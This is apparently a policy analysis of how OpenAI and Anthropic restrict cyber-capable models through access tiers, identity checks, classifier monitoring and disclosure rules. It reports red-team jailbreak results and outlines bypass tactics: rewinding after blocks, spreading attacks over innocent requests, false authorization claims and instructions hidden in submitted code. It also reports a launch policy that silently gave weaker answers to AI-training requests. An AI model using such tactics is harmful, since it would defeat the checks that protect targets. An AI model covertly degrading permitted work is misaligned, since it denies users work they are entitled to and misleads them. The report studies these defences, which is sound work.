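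The June and November scores are probably not comparable, because OpenAI had moved the test to a new, more secure setup by August. GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1%, the score that GPT-6 Cyber beat in November, is lower than the June score, but OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber in the new setup.

The specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, isn't better at everything. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access beat it at finding flaws and writing them up, partly because Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol with Blue access also did best on the standard version of ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit writing. So users with Blue access already had a highly skilled model, and much of what Red access added was fewer refusals.

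GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, was a larger step up in skill. OpenAI gave it first to selected Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* reports that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help keep an honest tester's agent out of other people's networks, but it helps less against a dishonest tester, who can include a victim's network in the scope.

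### One penetration test in every tier

Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to attack its patient website, which is in daily use. The firm's tester asks a model to exploit a known flaw in the site, gain administrator rights and find out which other machines he can reach from there. Under the two companies' rules, the outcome depends on his tier:

| Tier | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
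| Anthropic, public access | Fable 5's classifiers block it, and a weaker model answers |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | The tier doesn't cover it, but the tester can check whether the flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | The tier covers it if the firm also has approval to work for clients |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | The tier should cover it, but this job alone wouldn't qualify the firm |
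| OpenAI, public access | Filters or the model's own training stop it |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | No filter stops it, but the model refuses |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | The tier covers authorized testing, and the model will usually comply |

Both companies require their higher tiers for attacks on live systems. OpenAI's example of what GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses under Blue is a penetration test of a live production system. This limits the damage if the wrong person is admitted to a lower tier. A criminal who cheats his way into Defense Access or Blue gets help with studying software and its flaws, but he would still have to get around the remaining restrictions before the model would break into a network for him. If he gets into Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, the model will do most of what he wants, and the developer has to rely on monitoring to stop him.

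Anthropic's tiers cover only an organization's own systems by default, so working for clients requires separate approval. If the hospital had its own red team, that team could apply for Red Team Access and test the website without this second approval. Applicants with in-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic gets this assurance when it admits the team, then relies on the team to follow the rule with each later request.

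### Output-only access

Most hospitals have no red team, and many couldn't safely run a model that writes exploits. Output-only access gives such organizations the model's results without letting them prompt it. A product runs the model in the background on a fixed task and returns a finding, an alert or a patch.

Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, has worked this way with Mythos 5 since August. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the steps. The user chooses a collection of code, and Mythos searches it for vulnerabilities. The product then lists each one with its type, severity, the model's confidence and a suggested fix. The user works on the fix in Claude Code, using whatever models their organization already has, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic's partners are also building Mythos into their own security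 products.

Anthropic's rules for companies that serve customers with these models depend on how much access the customer has to the model. In a managed service, the company's staff operate the model and give the customer only finished work they have reviewed. The firm in the hospital example would have to work this way, and the arrangement resembles the testing service in the differential access framework. In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. In October, Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. By December, it also accepted them for constrained products that use Defense Access. It does not yet approve products whose users can prompt the model.

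Both developers also pay to spread defensive tools. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. It also started a program that sends engineers to help the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. These efforts apply Promote Access to the results of models that the companies otherwise restrict.

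Output-only access prevents the most direct kinds of misuse. A user can't ask the scanner for an exploit, get past its refusals over a long conversation or run it on a stranger's network. Someone who steals an account can use it only to scan code.

But an attacker can also use a finding. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, yet open-source code or code stolen from a rival looks much like the customer's own. If the scan found an unknown flaw, the user could keep it secret and have a less restricted model write the exploit. A user could also try to hide instructions to the model in the submitted code. The fixed output format would limit what the user got back, and Anthropic says it and its partners check that the model stays within its task.

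Output-only products can't do all of a tester's work either. A scan of source code won't reveal that an administrator reused a password or left a server open to the internet, and a tester has to try an intrusion to find out how far an intruder could get from there. Professional testers therefore need direct access to a permissive model, and the developer has to know who they are.

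## Identity verification and the abuse of accounts

Before giving a professional tester access to a permissive model, the developer needs to know who the tester is, whom they work for, which systems they may test and what they intend to do. A passport can prove the tester's name. Documents are also fair evidence of an employer, but they are weak evidence of permission to test a system and can't prove intent.

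### What documents can prove

An identity check compares a government document with the person who presents it. OpenAI and Anthropic use an outside company, Persona, for this. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants must have the physical document in hand and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots, digital driver's licenses and employee badges. If the face matches the document, the applicant is probably the person named on it. But a skilled forgery might pass, and so might someone who uses their own document to apply on behalf of another person.

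A business registration number shows that a company exists, and an email address at the company's domain suggests that the applicant has an account there. Neither shows what the company does. A criminal can register a company, and a government can run one as a front. Professional accreditation is better evidence because an outside body has examined the company's work.

Permission to test a system is harder to establish because the user often picks the system after the developer has approved the account. A signed contract can show that a hospital agreed to have its website tested on certain dates, but not that the user has permission to test the next target. OpenAI forbids users from testing systems that they neither own nor have explicit authorization to test, and relies on them to follow the rule.

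Customers can sometimes give technical proof of what they control. When they reach Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic has them run a command that proves they administer the cloud account. The command doesn't prove that they control the machines that the model will attack. A developer could demand similar proof for every target, which would make it harder to attack a stranger's server. This wouldn't help with open-source software, which an attacker can study on his own computer.

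Background checks and a record of responsibly reported flaws are evidence only of past behavior, and no document proves what a person intends to do. Anthropic bans any request with "stated malicious intent" in every tier, but attackers have no reason to state their intent.

### How individuals apply

OpenAI requires individuals who want Daybreak Blue to be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Before the identity check, they must also turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting with stricter login rules, and register at least one hardware security key. Persona then checks their identity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device.

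A hardware security key is a small device that stores a secret code and uses it to answer a challenge from the website at each login. The secret can't be copied off the device, so a criminal who buys a leaked password or tricks the user into typing it on a fake website still can't log in. OpenAI checks which model of key the user has registered and doesn't accept a passkey (a login credential that replaces a password) stored on a phone or in a password manager. In August, OpenAI announced that individual accounts would need hardware keys from September 1, and it later gave existing users until October 1.

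The identity check links a real person to the account once, and the key helps ensure that the same person is logging in months later. If a user removes the key or turns off Advanced Account Security, OpenAI can withdraw the approval, and the user has to verify their identity again.

Individuals who apply for Anthropic's Defense Access need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and must describe their security work and accept the program's terms. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require a login method that resists phishing, the theft of login details through fake messages or websites.

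Both companies limit what an impostor could gain by applying as an individual. Anthropic offers individuals only its lowest tier, although that tier includes Mythos. OpenAI opened Daybreak Red to individuals in August but no longer took individual applications by late 2026. Some people may have access as exceptions. An individual with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from Astra, the model OpenAI rated Critical.

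### How organizations apply

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how a company gets access. The company fills in a form about its work, and Persona then emails the contact person to verify the business. OpenAI itself reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable, and decides on Blue and Red separately. Approval takes effect only when the company's administrator turns on access for particular staff or projects.

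A company with Daybreak Red must use single sign-on, meaning employees reach the model through the company's own login system. When an employee leaves, the company can cut off their access to the model by closing that login. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and by default the company can send it automated requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

The hardware key rule covers individual accounts, not those that a company manages. In May, OpenAI let organizations attest instead that their single sign-on resisted phishing. This formal statement doesn't prove that the protection exists, but if it is false, OpenAI has a reason to end the company's access, and the company could face legal action.

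Anthropic asks every organization for its legal name, address and registration number, and only an owner or administrator of the organization's account may apply. For Red Team Access, the organization must also attest that it controls the devices its testers use, restricts their outgoing network traffic and runs background checks. Anthropic then asks for professional evidence, which depends on the kind of applicant:

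- **An in-house red team** needs proof that the company has a serious security program, such as a recognized security certificate or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. It also needs evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certifications, published research or a test report with the confidential parts removed.
- **An established testing firm** needs one credential in its own name. This can be a testing accreditation, full membership in an international forum of incident response teams, or recent credit for a flaw on the public list of known vulnerabilities.
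- **A smaller testing firm** without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a client reference or similar proof of work from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Applicants for Specialized Access must also show that they are authorized to test the kind of system in question and explain what work they can't do with Red Team Access.

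These requirements are quite good evidence that a firm is a real security business, because a new shell company would have to wait a year and find certified testers. They are much weaker evidence that the firm will have permission for each test, because the team only promises to get approval in advance.

OpenAI partly addresses the problem by letting companies with ordinary Daybreak access use it only for their own security work. A firm that sells security tests to clients, like the one the hospital hired in the earlier example, has to use OpenAI's separate partner program.

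### What a stricter check costs

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. A check that stops 95% of attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants would admit 5 attackers and turn away 4,995 defenders. About 98% of the people it rejected would be honest, because honest applicants far outnumber attackers. These numbers are illustrative. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides for applicants give no figures for how many attackers apply or get in.

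| Illustrative check | Attackers stopped | Honest applicants rejected | Attackers admitted | Defenders turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 1% | 20 | 999 |
| Moderate | 95% | 5% | 5 | 4,995 |
| Strict | 99% | 20% | 1 | 19,980 |
| Better evidence | 99% | 1% | 1 | 999 |

The moderate check keeps out 15 more attackers than the lenient one but turns away 3,996 more defenders, or about 270 for each additional attacker kept out. The strict check keeps out only 4 more attackers than the moderate one and turns away 14,985 more defenders, or about 3,700 for each additional attacker.

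Whether the strict check is worthwhile depends on what an attacker could do with the access. It could be worthwhile for a tier that allows attacks on power grids, where one attacker could do enormous damage and few honest people need access. If only 1,000 organizations applied for that tier, the check would turn away about 200 honest ones. The check would not be worthwhile for a tier that mostly helps people study malware and confirm reported flaws.

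With 1,000 malicious applicants instead of 100, the moderate check would admit 50 attackers and turn away 4,950 defenders. If a program attracted more criminals as its models improved, it would therefore admit more of them, even if its checks stayed equally accurate.

Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, as the last row of the table shows. For example, a public registry of accredited testers makes it easier to approve honest firms and harder to impersonate them. Rejecting more borderline cases reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful rejections.

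Second attempts also change how many defenders and attackers get in. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt. Suppose everyone the moderate check rejected applied once more, with the same chance of passing as before, independent of the first result. The program would then permanently reject only about 250 defenders, but it would admit about 10 attackers instead of 5.

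An applicant's chance of passing identity verification on a second attempt depends on why the first one failed. According to OpenAI, common reasons include a blurry photo, an expired document, details that don't match and technical faults, and an honest applicant can fix most of these. A skilled researcher who lacks the right credentials will probably fail again.

Errors can also cause people to lose access they already have. OpenAI admitted that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' Daybreak Blue access, and it apologized. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reported losing access after more than a month, applying again on the advice of support staff, and being told he was ineligible. Two others described similar problems.

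These reports come from the users themselves, and OpenAI did not say whether the fault had originally let in people it should have refused. But an honest user in this position can do little, because OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic lets people who have used up their attempts at an identity check ask its staff to review the case.

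### False identities, stolen accounts and insiders

An attacker with a **false identity** applies using forged documents, someone else's documents or a company that exists only on paper. Identity checks are mainly meant to catch this. They work best when the developer combines several kinds of evidence, because an applicant with a convincing fake passport may still have no history of client work.

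A criminal who steals an account avoids the application checks, because the account's honest owner has already passed them. Hardware keys are a strong defense against stolen passwords, but they help less if a criminal takes control of a computer on which the user is already logged in. Many organizations also connect their own programs to a model with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use it until it expires. Anthropic therefore limits these keys to seven days in Defense Access, and from December 15 it will no longer allow them there.

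**Resold accounts** are harder to prevent than stolen ones because the owner cooperates. He can pass the identity check and then hand over the login and the hardware key. Both companies prohibit this. The owner also takes a risk, since the account is in his name and the buyer may use it to commit a crime.

**Insiders** are authorized users who misuse their access. An identity check can't stop them because they are who they claim to be. The risk grows with the number of users, and one approval can cover many people. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people probably had access through the roughly 40 companies in Anthropic's program (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

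Caps on users reduce this risk. Under Specialized Access's limit of 25 users per organization, 200 organizations could have at most 5,000 users. If one in 1,000 of them misused the model (again an illustrative rate), there would be five such insiders, as many as the moderate check admitted from 100,000 applicants.

Contractors and customers of an approved firm may get access without the developer ever checking them. Anthropic tells organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm submit its own application. In the two higher tiers, an organization can add only members of the team named in its application. OpenAI forbids companies from reselling Daybreak access or passing it on to customers through their own products.

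### The reported unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

The best-known case of unauthorized access involved one of Anthropic's contractors. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview. They gained access on the day Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected companies.

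SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The members also guessed where the model was hosted. Quiroz-Gutierrez, relaying Bloomberg's account, wrote that to make this guess they used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

The evidence that the group had access is fairly strong. Bloomberg's report relied on one unnamed person, but also on documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a contractor's systems. It said it had no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

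It is less certain what the group did with the model. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) repeated the same unnamed person's claim that the group used it regularly, but not for cybersecurity. The April reports describe people using the hosted model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

Lindner concluded that if a "random Discord online forum" could break in, China must already have done so. This is a reasonable worry, but he offered no evidence of a Chinese break-in.

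The group never applied for access, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic's checks on applicants failed. Outsiders can still get into a program with strict entry requirements through a supplier that needs access for other reasons. A developer therefore has to apply its login and device rules to contractors and its own staff as well as to customers.

### Raising costs and holding users accountable

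OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but that, together with its other safeguards, they meaningfully reduce the risk. On this view, a check is useful if it makes misuse harder and gives the developer the name of someone to hold responsible.

Making accounts harder to get works well against casual attackers. Someone who could otherwise open an account with a throwaway email address needs a convincing identity and a hardware key. To use a permissive model that writes exploits, they also need a plausible security company. If the developer bans them, they have to find new identity documents as well as a new email address.

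A well-funded group can treat all this as a business expense. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1.2 million, and an attacker who could afford even a small part of that would probably not be deterred by the price of a false identity. The attacker would also need only one approved application for access to look for many flaws.

Accountability works best against insiders and people who sell their accounts, because their real names are on file and they could lose their jobs or face prosecution. Security firms also have a strong reason to supervise their staff, since Anthropic can withdraw the whole firm's access. But if an attacker uses a stolen account or another person's identity documents, the records identify the victim. And knowing an attacker's real name is of little use if he lives in a country that won't prosecute him.

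The developers' reply is enough to support using vetted access as a stopgap or as a complement to compute limits, since both can work even if some attackers get through. The claim that vetted access could replace compute limits needs more support, because a single attacker who was given access could find and exploit flaws in widely used software before the developer noticed. The forum group reportedly still had access to Mythos when Bloomberg published its story, so Anthropic may not have noticed the group's use for some time.

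## Usage monitoring and the blocking of requests

Once someone has an account, whether or not they obtained it honestly, the developer can stop misuse only by monitoring its activity. Some safeguards act within seconds, while the model is answering, and others act days later, when the developer reviews stored traffic. The best-documented example is Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

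### From a request to a closed account

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a probe first checks every request to the model. The probe examines the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, looking for patterns typical of suspicious cyber work. Only the requests it flags go on to a more thorough check by a misuse classifier, which is a separate language model. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

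Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks that its own automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, using one tool after another, because these make large-scale misuse possible. Long tasks also matter because an attack often doesn't look like one at the start. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average (a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result). Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in that test.

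After a block, Fable usually passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. At launch, Anthropic made an exception for requests for help with training frontier AI models, giving users worse answers without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that users protested and Anthropic switched to a visible fallback within two days. Honest users need to know when they are getting a weaker model, but the notice also tells attackers that their attempt has failed and that they should try something else.

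Anthropic then stores the traffic for 30 days, whether or not a classifier flagged it. The company can review it later to find misuse that no single request reveals, such as an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests. If it finds misuse, it can close the account. It can also find new jailbreaks and false alarms, which it uses to improve the classifiers.

Closing accounts matters because attackers can keep trying. If the classifiers miss 2% of harmful requests, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.98^50). If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each block, so their true odds are probably better. A banned attacker can also open another account, although identity checks make this harder.

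### The safety margin

No classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so the developer has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and allowing more harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company allows only requests that look very clearly safe and deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin.

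Suppose users send a million security-related requests in a week, and 1,000 of them are part of real attacks. With a narrow margin, the classifiers might miss 100 of the harmful requests and block 10,000 harmless ones. With a wide margin, they might miss 20 and block 100,000. The wide margin would stop 80 more harmful requests but block 90,000 more harmless ones, or 1,125 for each additional harmful request stopped.

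Blocking some harmless requests to stop a harmful one could still be worthwhile. A harmful request might lead to a hospital being hacked, while a customer whose harmless request is blocked still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. The trade-off is worse for defenders, because the blocked requests are concentrated among people who do security work.

The margin also weakens jailbreaks, since the wider it is, the further a jailbreak has to reach before it helps an attacker. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. Minor jailbreaks get through only requests in the margin, which are probably harmless. Narrow jailbreaks unlock a particular harmful behavior. Universal jailbreaks, which worry Anthropic most, unlock a whole class of harmful behaviors.

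Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After the June suspension, it widened the margin again with a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the bypass that led to the suspension. This change also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

By September, Anthropic was ready to relax some of these restrictions. The *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, says that any user may ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still block searches in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that vendors ship. The reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code of what they defend, while attackers often have only the compiled program. This rule is easier to apply than a guess about a user's motives, but it does not protect open-source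 software, because attackers can read its source code too.

Anthropic has also narrowed its biology safeguards, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that many fewer harmless biology requests now trigger the classifier than at launch. So a developer can narrow a wide margin as it learns where its classifiers go wrong. But each more capable model gives the developer a reason to widen the margin again. Anthropic kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 than for its less capable Opus 5 because the newer model has stronger cyber abilities.

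### How often the safeguards refuse defenders

Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. This figure is weak evidence of how often they interrupt defenders, because it covers all the classifiers, including those for biology and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. It also averages over all customers, most of whom don't work in security. If 2% of sessions were security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the average could still be below 5%.

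A low average can hide large effects in particular fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards reduced Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, from 93% to 56%. The safeguards then covered most of biology and chemistry. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The tasks in the two groups differed, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much performance users lose when their tasks are diverted.

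In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models, but gave no overall rate. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.5% completion rate can't be used to estimate it, because OpenAI's test covered only advanced offensive requests. OpenAI also published sample prompts, including one for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the program. A professional tester imitating an intruder might want it, but so would a thief, so refusing such a request from the public is hardly a mistake.

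A better measure uses samples of ordinary work. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, such as writing secure code or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5's did, but more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. However, the sample leaves out defenders who had already stopped using Claude because of earlier blocks, and the result depends on which sessions the language model classified as defensive.

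The evidence suggests that public safeguards block nearly all advanced offensive work, but also an appreciable amount of clearly defensive work. Anthropic has reduced the amount of defensive work it blocks and, according to its own tests, has not let through more advanced offensive work.

### What testers found

Anthropic judges its safeguards by how much effort and skill it takes to get past them. It expects them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top specialists, but not to be perfect.

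The largest test was a bug bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan, that paid people for working jailbreaks. By June 5, 2026, the public part had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took on the order of 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two attempts succeeded on single tasks, both of which were among the simpler and more dual-use ones. A private part received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

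These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The public contestants attacked Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable's, and only the private ones attacked Fable itself. Contestants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, both of which a serious attacker would try. The 100,000 attempts took 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each, which suggests many quick tries and little patient work.

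The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, got further in less time. Anthropic gave it the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. The institute was still working on this when Fable 5 came out. It warned that these were interim results and that the time it spent doesn't measure how strong the safeguards are, partly because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks as it went.

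Anthropic's own automated attacker had advantages that the bounty contestants lacked. In each attempt at a task, it could take up to 400 turns with the model and rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of a set of fairly simple offensive tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, but only 5% with Fable 5. In a revised version of the test in September, Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5.

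Outside firms also tested both versions for Anthropic. In the first round they mostly attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards very like Fable 5's.

| Tester and target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, first round | 5 days adapting an earlier bypass, about 5 more on another approach | One exploit for a Firefox flaw, success on several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, first round | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No success |
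| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable alone, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, Fable 5.1 | 24 files of flawed code and 200 questions | No working exploits, useful answers to 2 questions |

Trajectory Labs' work on Fable 5.1 ended in a working exploit in four sessions. Fable supplied only part of the material, and the critical steps came from elsewhere. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable. That may be right, but the sessions also show that a system that checks one conversation at a time can miss a harmful project, so it also needs the later review.

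The US government's verdict on Fable 5's safeguards is the most favorable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested them before and after the June changes, and Anthropic says the center's researchers agree that both versions are extraordinarily strong. This verdict is also the hardest to assess, because Anthropic's statement doesn't give the tasks, testing hours or success rates.

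OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks. This figure isn't comparable with those above because it measures how often the model itself refuses, before any outside filter acts, and because the jailbreaks were different.

The tests are good evidence that an ordinary criminal can't cheaply turn Fable into an attack tool. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5's final safeguards, and none produced an answer to a harmful request. The tests also show that specialists could get partial results within days. A criminal would also have to keep his accounts open while he experimented, but a well-funded group could afford both the specialists and the accounts.

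### Scoring a jailbreak

A reported "jailbreak" of a model can be anything from a trick that gets one harmless answer to a method that removes every restriction. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale to tell these apart. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the published version is an early draft.

The scale runs from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

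| What the score measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The output greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
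| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Assessors can't lower the resulting level, but they can raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, for example because the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever its other scores would be.

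Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging tool that many Java programs use. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run commands on other people's servers. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been high, because the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems that nobody knew to defend. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so if someone used the same jailbreak to find the same flaw in the same code today, they would gain nothing and the jailbreak would score zero.

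This makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. Anthropic made a similar argument about the bypass behind the June suspension, since weaker models could find the same flaws. But if several companies release equally capable models with weak safeguards, a scale that measures only the added danger gives a low score to a jailbreak of any one of them, because it adds little to what the others already offer. Every developer could then report only minor jailbreaks even though attackers had all the help they wanted.

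The discoverability score is also a problem because it reflects how soon many people might use a jailbreak. That is a reasonable concern about casual attackers, but a jailbreak that a skilled group spent months developing and kept secret would score lower, even though the group could use it freely. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, but its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is easy to find, easy to use and universal. A secret jailbreak could do serious harm without meeting that description.

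A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in scoring them low, particularly if a high score might lead a government to suspend the model. The rule against lowering scores helps with this only if someone else can check the four scores that go into the sum. Anthropic has promised to share significant jailbreaks with the US government and let it test the fixes, which would allow some checking.

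### Watching vetted users

Vetted users don't need a jailbreak for most of what the tests covered, because their tiers relax the filters and, in Daybreak Red, the model's own refusals. The results for Fable therefore provide almost no evidence of how well a developer could stop a criminal who had got into one of these programs.

The model's own training still provides some protection, since even a permissive model may refuse plainly criminal requests. But the model can't confirm what users tell it, which gives a dishonest tester reason to claim authorization falsely. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify.

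In August, OpenAI listed monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations among its remaining controls, and promised better monitoring within weeks. In its November announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI mentioned both detecting misuse and blocking high-risk activity, so some requests apparently remain off limits even in the most permissive tier. OpenAI also urges customers to turn on a feature that reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. This helps when an agent goes too far by mistake, but is less useful against a customer who intends harm, because organizations can adapt the review rules to their own work.

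Monitoring therefore depends mostly on reviewing stored traffic, which is harder for vetted users than for the public. A long series of requests for exploits is unusual for an ordinary subscriber but routine for a red team. Reviewers have to find the one job that the team had no permission to do, and they usually can't see the contract that would show what was permitted.

Review also comes late. Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known Windows flaw, so the user might have saved the exploit and left before a review the next morning. The developer could still limit the damage by closing the account, warning the software's maker and perhaps identifying the culprit, but these steps wouldn't prevent the first attack.

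All of this requires stored data. The 30-day retention rule covers all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar or greater ability, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the models through other companies' platforms. Anthropic says it won't use the data to train new models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. It logs each time a person views the data, and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Automated analysis can reduce how much people need to read. For example, when Anthropic measured how often Fable 5.1 blocked vulnerability research, a language model graded the traffic and the company used only aggregated results.

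Monitoring poses an unusually high privacy risk to defenders. Their traffic may include a company's private source code, a map of its network and a list of its unfixed security flaws. A thief who stole 30 days of such records would have the results of many organizations' security tests. Confidentiality promises to clients may also prevent a testing firm from letting another company store this material.

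A shorter period would reduce that risk but make slow attacks harder to detect. Even with a 30-day period, if someone prepares an attack over two months, the records of the first month will be gone by the end. Keeping the data for a year would solve most of this problem, but a thief could then steal about twelve times as much.

If a developer doesn't store a customer's traffic, it can't review that traffic later, so its live safeguards have to catch all misuse. This might be acceptable for a public model with strict classifiers, but it is much harder to justify for a permissive model, where the developer has relaxed the classifiers and relies on later review to compensate. Anthropic avoids the problem by requiring customers of its Mythos-class models to let their traffic be stored. A bank or government agency that can't accept this condition has to use a weaker model, even if Anthropic could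 thoroughly verify the identities of its staff.

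## Coordinated disclosure and the defenders' head start

Even if identity checks and monitoring perfectly limited the permissive models to honest defenders, early access would produce little more than a list of ways to break in until someone fixed the flaws they found and users installed the fixes.

### Deadlines and exceptions

Maintainers want a flaw kept quiet until they have fixed it, but users want to hear about it soon, because attackers may already know about it and users can sometimes protect themselves by turning off the affected feature. Coordinated disclosure balances these interests by setting a deadline for publication. Without one, a maintainer could ignore a private report indefinitely.

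By convention, finders publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic has followed this convention, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter periods for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027:

| Situation | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | Publish after 90 days | Publish after 30 days |
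| Lower severity | Publish after 90 days | Publish after 45 days |
| Maintainer doesn't reply | Go to an outside coordinator after 30 days | Go to an outside coordinator after 15 days |
| Patch is available | Wait 45 days before giving full technical details | Wait 30 days |
| Attackers already use the flaw | Publish after 7 days | Publish after 7 days |

Longer disclosure periods made sense when people wrote every fix by hand and a second finder was unlikely to discover the same flaw. Models can now help write fixes, and Anthropic sees separate finders discovering the same flaw more often.

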